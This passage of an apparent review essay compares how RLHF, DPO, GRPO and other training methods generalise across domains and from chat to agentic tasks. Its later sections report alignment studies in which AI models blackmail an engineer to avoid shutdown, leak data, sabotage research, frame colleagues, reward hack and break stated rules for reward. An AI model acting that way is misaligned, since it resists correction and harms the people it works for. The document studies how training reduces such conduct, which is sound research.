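The second task, following instructions, used existing models trained in much the same way on AlpacaFarm, a set of machine-written instructions. The two targets were AlpacaEval, a mixed collection of requests from other datasets, and instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference.

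RLHF beat SFT on every test set, which is the usual basis for saying that it generalises better. The generalisation gap, meaning the drop in performance from familiar to new inputs, gives that claim less support. In summarisation the gap was about the same for all three methods. It was also about equal on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's head-to-head win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher there than on the familiar instructions. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step instructions.

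A human check on 25 articles casts some doubt on the news result too. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The check is too small to overturn the finding, but it leaves open how much of RLHF's advantage on news a reader would notice.

The reward model agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Human annotators also agree with one another less often on the news pairs, so the reward model may be no worse at judging news. Yet when it was used to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, the chosen summaries fell as far behind on news as the SFT model's ordinary ones. The reward model could still identify good news summaries, but the SFT model wrote too few of them.

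Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with OPT, another family of open models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on one part of the Reddit data, such as the shorter posts, and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-N sampling again ranked first and SFT last. The gap for RLHF tended to shrink as the models grew.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

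Karouzos and colleagues returned to the question with more training methods and two newer pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B. Their three source-target pairs went from Reddit posts to news articles, from the engineers' forum to the cooks' forum, and from harmful requests about cybercrime to ones about violence. They had human preference labels for the source domains but only unlabelled text for the targets.

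GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary or forum answer with a reference. On 60 questions per forum, it agreed with individual human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time.

The study covers SFT and five preference objectives. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which train on new responses from the current policy. The other three are offline methods, which use a fixed set of responses. One of these is DPO. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), doesn't need pairs and learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and preference learning in one loss and has no reference model:

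$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{odds}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{odds}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big]$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response. In the second, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-odds of the preferred and dispreferred responses, where a response with probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the preference counts.

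The table shows win rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Reddit data alone.

| Training | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

DPO transferred to news, adding 22 points over SFT even though its training data contained no news articles. But the model also over-specialised, because DPO added 30 points on Reddit and so widened the gap between the two domains.

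Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are brittle under domain shift and that GRPO prevents over-specialisation. The gaps between Reddit and news scores fit that conclusion, but the news scores themselves don't, because DPO, GRPO and PPO finished within two points of one another on news. Nearly all the difference between their gaps comes from their Reddit scores. A developer who wanted a news summariser would have little reason to prefer any of the three, and one who also cared about Reddit would choose DPO.

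PPO's gap between domains looks best because PPO made the model worse on Reddit posts, lowering its score from 59.57 to 44.30, below even the untrained model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's well-known instability and don't credit PPO with a more general skill.

The criticism of brittleness applies better to the other two offline methods, ORPO and KTO. After ORPO, the model scored 35.30 on news, slightly less than after SFT alone. With KTO applied directly to the pretrained model, the score was only 41.00 and the gap was 38 points.

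The results for OLMo-3-7B are another reason not to rank methods by their gaps. When SFT used news data and the preferences came from Reddit, DPO had a larger gap than GRPO (30.60 versus 15.91) but also scored higher on news (60.40 versus 52.14).

The larger gaps plausibly arise because DPO's pairs are fixed, so every training step reinforces whatever sets the preferred Reddit summaries apart, including features that only Reddit readers care about. GRPO's training responses change along with the policy. In this test, though, the extra specialisation seems to have hurt DPO's performance on news only slightly.

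The SFT data mattered at least as much as the preference objective. After SFT alone, on both Reddit and news examples, Llama scored 57.31 on news, and DPO on Reddit preferences then raised this to 68.50. Without SFT, DPO scored 85.17 on Reddit but only 38.29 on news.

The order of training also mattered. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave a news score of 56.40, while the reverse order gave 35.22, far below the 54.90 from news data alone. Karouzos and colleagues think that late training on news disrupts the summarising skill learned from Reddit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on news never learned that skill from Reddit and still scored higher.

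### Cooking questions and harmful requests

The gaps between the two forums are small, within about eight points of zero for every method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that signals of helpfulness transfer more easily than style.

The scores support a simpler explanation, that training on the engineers' forum did very little to improve cooking answers. The pretrained Llama model had a win rate of 61.37 on cooking questions. It scored 60.08 after SFT on engineers' answers and 61.45 after DPO. The near-zero gap here coincides with almost no gain from transfer.

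The judge may also have missed differences in what the responses covered. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve a purpose. The response from the model trained on engineers' answers explained how they absorb fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. The response from a model also trained on cooks' answers was about stock, gravy and herbs.

The version of the judge that penalises engineering style was meant to catch this difference, but it doesn't isolate it. It lowered the score of Llama after SFT on the cooks' own answers by 3.5 points, about as much as it lowered the scores of the engineer-trained models. Its instructions call for a professional culinary persona, and many people who answer questions on a cooking forum are presumably amateurs.

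Karouzos and colleagues scored safety on harmful requests with OpenAI's moderation filter and report that refusal of cybercrime requests didn't transfer to violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs raised Llama's safety score from 38.40 to 43.90 on cybercrime and from 32.90 to 39.50 on violence. These scores are poor, but the gain is slightly larger on violence. The model had hardly learned to refuse, so there was little to transfer. The labels may be part of the reason, because they record which of two responses is safer, not whether either is safe.

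When training improved a model's score on cybercrime, much of the improvement carried over to violence. Applying KTO directly to OLMo raised the model's cybercrime score from 35.94 to 74.52 and its violence score from 48.22 to 76.49.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative safety test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained LLaMA 7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Karouzos and colleagues had split by type of harm, then tested the models on harmful requests from two other collections. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing, as judged by Llama-3.1-70B.

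| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

Refusals carried over to the new collections far better in models trained with DPO and PPO than in those trained with the other methods. DPO's rate of false refusals was at most 2.2%, so the difference did not come from refusing everything. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the source data, KTO looked slightly safer than PPO and ORPO was only a few points behind, so a developer who tested only on that data would have missed most of the difference.

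The SFT model, unlike all the others, had seen no safety data, so the SFT row shows their starting point and not what SFT on safety examples could do. Best-of-16 drew its candidates from this same SFT model and chose among them using a reward model trained on safety data. This improved the results somewhat, but it could pick a refusal only if the SFT model had written one. Kirk and colleagues had found the same limit with news summaries.

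Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's results come from the imitation term in its loss, which keeps the method close to SFT. This is consistent with the weak news score that Karouzos and colleagues found after ORPO.

### A larger model as the source of preferred answers

Karouzos and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model generates training data for the target domain, as an alternative to relying on transfer from the source domain. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three summaries of each news article. Each summary became the preferred response in a pair, with the dataset's original summary as the dispreferred one.

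This gave the highest scores in nearly every setting. Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.37 on news with SFT on the teacher's summaries and 78.50 with SFT and DPO. It scored roughly 72 to 76 on cooking questions, where most other methods scored about 60. Its safety score on violence passed 95% under every objective except PPO.

The teacher might have helped by writing better than the people whose summaries it replaced, or by providing examples from the right domain. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher write preferred summaries for Reddit posts as well. The table shows the resulting win rates on news.

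| Training data | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original data | 36.07 | 58.09 |
| Reddit, preferred summaries by the teacher | 44.15 | 62.88 |
| News, preferred summaries by the teacher | 83.37 | 78.50 |

Domain relevance explains most of the improvement. Better writing accounts for 8 points with SFT and 5 with DPO, while switching to the right domain with the same teacher adds another 39 and 16.

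Very little of this data was necessary. With a tenth of it, the news score rose from 83.37 to 83.68 under SFT, fell from 78.50 to 77.08 under DPO, and rose slightly under KTO and ORPO. The model is therefore probably learning a style of writing rather than a large body of knowledge about news.

The scores may overstate how well the method works. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 of the synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary to the original in 96.5% of the news pairs. In the final test, the same judge compared the original summaries with those of a model trained to imitate that teacher. A high win rate shows that the model learned to imitate the teacher, but it is weaker evidence of what newspaper readers would prefer. Humans checked the judge's choices only on the forum questions.

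Preference learning also contributed little here, since imitating the teacher alone did better on news than imitation followed by DPO. For OLMo, SFT on the teacher's refusals gave a safety score of 95.64 on violence, and adding DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered it to 63.14. KTO and ORPO did not cause such a drop.

### The loss of variety

Several studies find that models which score better also write less varied text. Kirk and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 summaries of the same post and converting each into a vector that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between the vectors, so 16 identical summaries would score zero:

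$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad K = 16$$

For the largest OPT model, diversity between summaries of the same post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF, so asking the RLHF model for another version produces almost the same summary again. Diversity between summaries of different posts was 0.73 for both. The LLaMA model lost a little variety across posts after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to write in one particular way whatever the input.

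Kirk and colleagues tried values of the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.0. A stronger penalty reduced diversity further and generally lowered quality, even though it ties the policy to the more varied SFT model.

Karouzos and colleagues used the same measure on Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
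| Reddit and news for SFT, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With pseudo-labels, diversity collapsed as completely under SFT as under DPO, so the cause must be the teacher's summaries rather than preference training itself. PPO and GRPO kept more diversity, possibly because they train on the policy's own responses. Online methods don't always have this advantage, though, since PPO had the lowest diversity of all after training on Reddit.

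The collapse is easy to see in the model's summaries of three articles, about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. All three opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues, describes or advises. The teacher's summaries followed this pattern 10.5% of the time, about as often as the model's did. A model trained with DPO on Reddit data summarised the same articles in three different voices. The judge assessed one article at a time, so it couldn't penalise the repetition.

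Low diversity matters less in summarisation, because two summaries of the same article ought to agree, and the pseudo-labelled model's summaries did contradict one another less. It would be a serious defect in fiction or brainstorming. For open-ended work, Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT on a mixture of source and target data. This scored about 26 points lower on news than pseudo-labelled SFT but kept a diversity of 0.31.

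Janiak and colleagues also found that preference training usually reduced semantic diversity, with ORPO the exception. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, restored some diversity. The answers became less concise, but their factual accuracy did not fall.

### Why comparisons of training methods disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, compared SFT and DPO on equal amounts of data, using a model that takes images as well as text. They combined the gain on the source domain, $G_S$, and the gain on the target domain, $G_T$, into a single "generalisation factor":

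$$\Gamma = \frac{(1+b^2)\,G_S\,G_T}{b^2\,G_S + G_T}$$

They set $b$ to 2, which gives the target more weight. The result is low if either gain is low, so a method can't score well without improving on the source. DPO scored higher than SFT, and its lead grew with training.

For Llama's Reddit-to-news results, this formula gives 42.7 for DPO and 33.3 for GRPO. The two methods rank in the opposite order on the generalisation gap and tie on the news score alone. A claim that one method "generalises better" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

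The kind of shift also matters. Chen and colleagues tested models on questions that required a different answer format from the training data. Models trained with SFT learned the training format quickly but did poorly when the format changed. Those trained with DPO learned more slowly but handled the change better, and those trained with DPO plus an SFT loss did best. For their full method, Chen and colleagues then built preference pairs in which both responses reach the right answer but the rejected one breaks the required format. A change of format is a narrow shift, so the results provide little evidence about whether DPO would also do better than SFT when the topic or the readers change.

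Studies of reasoning tasks compare SFT with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which differs from learning preferences. The best known is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025). According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), it found that SFT lowered performance on unfamiliar variants of four tasks by 8% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3% to 61%. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* also tried SFT on more varied solutions, including imperfect attempts, but the model still overfitted, which the paper attributes to SFT itself and not the data.

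*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes this, reporting that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks when the training data are suitable. The summarisation results are closer to this view, since adding news examples to the SFT data raised Llama's news score by 21 points. However, this gain doesn't show that SFT generalises to a new domain, because the training data included news.

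Online methods are also harder to run well, so a poor result may reflect poor tuning. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapts a small Llama model to statistics, reports that GRPO's gains were unstable and that it often harmed general abilities, while DPO preserved both general and specialist skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that PPO with careful tuning and on-policy sampling can equal or beat DPO on difficult alignment tasks. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty after false refusals rose steeply when the policy moved too far from its starting point. Their PPO model was among the safest. The PPO model that lost its ability to summarise Reddit posts had a KL penalty a quarter as strong as theirs, although the two set-ups differ in many other ways.

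Newer versions of DPO are designed to prepare models during training for a later shift in the data. *TPO* (2026) points out that standard DPO minimises its loss on the pairs it has and makes no allowance for different data later. It proposes to guard jointly against changes in the group of people, in the prompts they write and in their preferences, which earlier robust variants of DPO did not do. The move from Reddit to news involves at least two of these changes, because the texts differ, and so does the kind of summary that suits them.

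## Whether training on chat carries over to agentic tasks

A policy that moves from Reddit posts to news articles still only writes text, while an agent also acts through tools. An agent may also have opportunities to cause harm that no one asked for, whereas in chat the harmful request usually comes from a user. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model handles a company's email, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Nobody asks it to do either, and behaving well means accepting its replacement.

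Few experiments on the shift from chat to agentic tasks use preference data. Most use SFT on example responses or train on documents about how an AI should behave. Results from one kind of data may not hold for another.

### RLHF that worked only in chat

The most direct evidence on preference training comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers started with models that had learned reward hacking while training on programming tasks. These models then misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and the researchers could check where RLHF removed the misbehavior.

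RLHF on ordinary chat-like prompts made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A developer who tested them only in chat would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Adding more varied prompts to the RLHF data helped. These prompts went beyond chat, which brought the training data closer to the agentic tests and left the model with less to generalise. The improvement is therefore good evidence that RLHF can align an agent when the training prompts cover more than chat, but weak evidence that chat data alone could align one with better technique.

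*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated the first half of the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though the prompt also told them not to hack. When the models could learn about the hacks only from documents, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models didn't.

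Broader misconduct was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that learned from documents, the average rate across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and one test accounted for most of the misconduct. In that test the model can frame a colleague, and in one run it did so 65% of the time. Training on the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiments.

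So reward hacking doesn't reliably produce a broadly misaligned model, and the outcome seems to depend on the model and the training set-up. The replication has little bearing on the contrast between chat and agentic tasks, because its pipeline ends with reinforcement learning on programming problems, with no RLHF safety stage afterwards.

### How training can fix one setting and leave another alone

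Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that a language model behaves like a mixture of several fixed policies $\pi_i$, each with its own habits in each setting:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If training changes only the weights $w_i$, then following the gradient of the average reward gives

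$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,\big(r_i - \bar R\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts and $\bar R$ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that do worse than the best one on the training prompts lose their weight over time. What a policy does elsewhere has no effect, because it never appears in $r_i$.

Suppose there are three policies. The first behaves well everywhere and starts with a weight of 0.2. The second behaves well only in chat, the third behaves badly everywhere, and each starts with a weight of 0.4. On chat prompts they get rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so the average reward $\bar R$ is 0.6. At the start of training, the weight $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.08 for the first policy and 0.16 for the second, and falls at a rate of 0.24 for the third. Training on chat eliminates the policy that behaves badly everywhere, but it also widens the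 second policy's lead over the first. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in general, any initial lead grows among policies that tie for the highest reward.

They then built such a model from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They used SFT to train it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero, although the two sets contained the same questions. The pattern also appeared with larger models and when the two sets came from different benchmarks.

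The researchers induced this failure deliberately and based the reward on correct answers instead of preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary training. But it suggests two remedies. A developer can train on prompts where the good policy and the good-in-chat policy behave differently, or give the good policy more weight before reinforcement learning starts. Anthropic has tried versions of both.

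### What Claude 4's alignment data left out

In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from other companies did similar things. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or another part of the training might have produced it as a side effect. Or the alignment training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

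They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat RLHF data with no agentic tool use. Such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat.

Several observations support this. Even in the baseline run, misconduct declined during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the cause. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI tend to go. The training had apparently taught the model to behave well as Claude, but this good behaviour could weaken when the model took on another character.

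The evidence is still indirect. A direct test would add agentic preference data, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tried other remedies that used demonstrations and documents.

### Near-copies of the test

The first training scenarios closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language-model judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and supervised fine-tuning used about 10,000 of them.

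Training on examples of the right choice in situations very similar to the tests lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests that covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, had not learned well how an AI should act in these situations. If so, the gap in the chat data had affected both the preference model and Claude, and more RLHF on agentic prompts with the same preference model would not have been a reliable fix.

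Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind also found, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, that filtering demonstrations works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Gemini that had been through SFT only and that committed blackmail in the same scenario, which they call highly contrived. They traced the behaviour largely to the teacher model that had written Gemini's demonstrations. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data transmit the blackmail.

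### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then kept the scenarios and changed the responses. They generated the new responses by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and they deleted these instructions before training. The assistant turned down the unethical option even without the instructions, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations when it had them. SFT on the best of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 3%. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

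In the most effective dataset, the user, not Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and possible safeguards but leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid. The conversation involves no tools and no threat to Claude.

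| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the three tests, the model trained on the advice data did as well as the one trained on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also did better outside those tests, with the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, hardly ever committed blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often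 than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

This is the strongest evidence that training on chat can carry over to agentic tasks. The format differs between training and test, and the model gives advice in one and has to act in the other, but the value at stake is much the same. The pipeline that produced the dilemmas began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Many of the dilemmas involve breaking norms or evading oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same three tests, which favours whichever dataset happens to suit those tests.

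The content of the answers mattered more than their subject. Claude first answered each dilemma with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Without this rewrite, misconduct on the tests was 19%, barely lower than with no training, so ordinary conversations about ethical dilemmas would apparently have achieved little. Skipping a similar rewrite of the prompts raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error.

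These figures come from SFT on demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. Preference training could therefore plausibly benefit too, provided the reward model could identify the better responses. Their own preference model failed to do so on the near-copies.

### Tools that the task didn't need

One of their experiments comes closer to RLHF, because the model learns from rewards for its own responses. Anthropic's existing safety exercises covered many topics, but in nearly all of them a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. A system prompt is a developer's description of the model's job, given before the user writes anything.

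Kutasov and colleagues left the users' messages unchanged but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which included purported justifications for helping with the harmful request. The exercises were still chat, because the model never needed the tools and a human user was always present.

The model improved faster on the agentic tests when reinforcement learning used a mixture of original and augmented exercises than when it used only the original ones. The effect was small but statistically significant. The augmented exercises added both tools and system prompts, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

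The result fits the example of the three invented policies. If a model behaves well only in bare chat, prompts that all look like bare chat can't reveal the limitation. Adding a list of tools makes a harmful request look a little more like agentic work, and rewarding good behaviour on such requests weakens the association between good behaviour and chat. Adding the list also takes little work, since nobody has to build a working environment for the tools. The study's tests don't show how much more the model would have improved if some exercises had required real action.

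### Demonstrations that fit more than one principle

Li and colleagues have a different explanation for why good demonstrations can fail, which they call underspecification. Demonstrations show what to do but are compatible with many reasons for doing it, and a model that learns the wrong reason will go wrong in a new setting. Their remedy, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on the demonstrations. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how it should behave.

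Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dataset in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. That choice could reflect a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then went through SFT on the same cheese conversations. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the conversations.

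The method also worked on the test with the company's email. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement. They trained the models on documents about the spec and then on single-exchange conversations, none of them agentic. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, SFT on conversations that included written reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%.

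Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Without the 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B would have needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to do as well. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 for demonstrations without reasoning and 10 for demonstrations with it. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero misconduct with or without the documents. The documents may add little for a developer who already trains on many demonstrations with reasoning, although a harder test might still show a difference.

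Li and colleagues also varied the spec. One version contained only five rules, a second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and a third instead added detailed sub-rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct. The explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

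The spec covered the same motives that the test exploits. As with the advice on users' dilemmas, the model had to apply a principle in a new format, but the principle was the right one for the test. Li and colleagues used only demonstrations and documents. Preference pairs plausibly have the same weakness, because a label records which response was better but not why.

### Documents that made no difference to agents

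OpenAI tested another kind of alignment document and got a less encouraging result. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents, mostly fiction, articles and lecture-style texts, about AIs that choose the right action. The second trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

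On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. This order did not hold in chat, where both versions trained on documents about AI behaviour scored at least as well as the third on every test. The version trained on bad examples scored highest on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in reinforcement learning.

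The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly on agentic tasks. The tests covered covert rule-breaking, as well as programming problems that no honest solution could pass. The ranking varied between tests, and the version trained on good examples came first on some and last on another.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on documents improved agentic behaviour. A large set of texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The three set-ups differ in several ways.

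| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | discussions of a spec about self-preservation | discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | scenarios in which an AI chooses well |
| Tokens | 41 million in the scaling test | up to about 350 million | about 340 million |
| Next stage | demonstrations of good behaviour | general chat transcripts | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks |
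| Agentic test | harmful acts to avoid replacement | blackmail | covert rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks |
| Effect of the documents | large, together with demonstrations | large | none on average |

The number of tokens can't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used about eight times as many as Li and colleagues. The lack of safety training is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents combined with demonstrations of good behaviour, and OpenAI left such demonstrations out to isolate the effect of the documents. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a large effect after only general chat transcripts.

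The content of the documents may matter too. OpenAI's documents describe other AIs in particular situations and explain why each AI avoided the alternative. Anthropic's most effective documents discussed Claude's constitution at length or imitated ordinary web text about it, so they described the character the assistant was supposed to have. No experiment has tested both kinds of document in the same pipeline.

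The choice of test may explain more of the disagreement than either. OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail scenario, which it counted as a chat test. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs did better on it than both others. The two companies' results therefore agree on roughly the behaviour that Kutasov and colleagues measured. OpenAI's null result concerns other behaviour, including cheating on coding problems, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

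Later training may also erase the effect of the documents. In the Anthropic experiments the effect lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used exercises aimed at harmlessness, which should strengthen the effect. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, yet alignment still improved during it on every chat test except blackmail, and OpenAI concludes that further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. Neither study measured whether documents about a constitution still affect an agent after a long period of training on coding tasks alone.

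### Training on agentic tasks directly

Developers can also train directly on agentic tasks instead of relying on transfer from chat, though no training set will cover every task an agent might face. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested how far such training carries over, using GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on simulated workplace tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted approach. One policy was rewarded only for its work, while another also lost a point if its record contained any violation.

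Training on the work reward alone made the model more productive but less obedient. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model eventually profited from violations in 97.9% of its attempts at one kind of task. This matters for chat-based alignment because developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning on agentic work. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a standard set of chat data can't be expected to keep up as that training grows and changes.

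The effect of the penalty carried over to new tasks. Shen trained a policy on tasks involving resource limits and tested it on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the evidence requirements changed during the task. It completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a policy trained on the work reward alone, and both did all the work. When the rules allowed more, the policy trained with the penalty used the extra permission, so it hadn't just become more cautious overall.

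A program detected the violations, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, not about preference data. The shift between training and test tasks was also smaller than the shift from chat to agentic work, because the same method generated both sets of tasks. The instructions always stated the rules, whereas in the email test the model has to recognise for itself that an available action is wrong.

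### An assessment from inside Anthropic

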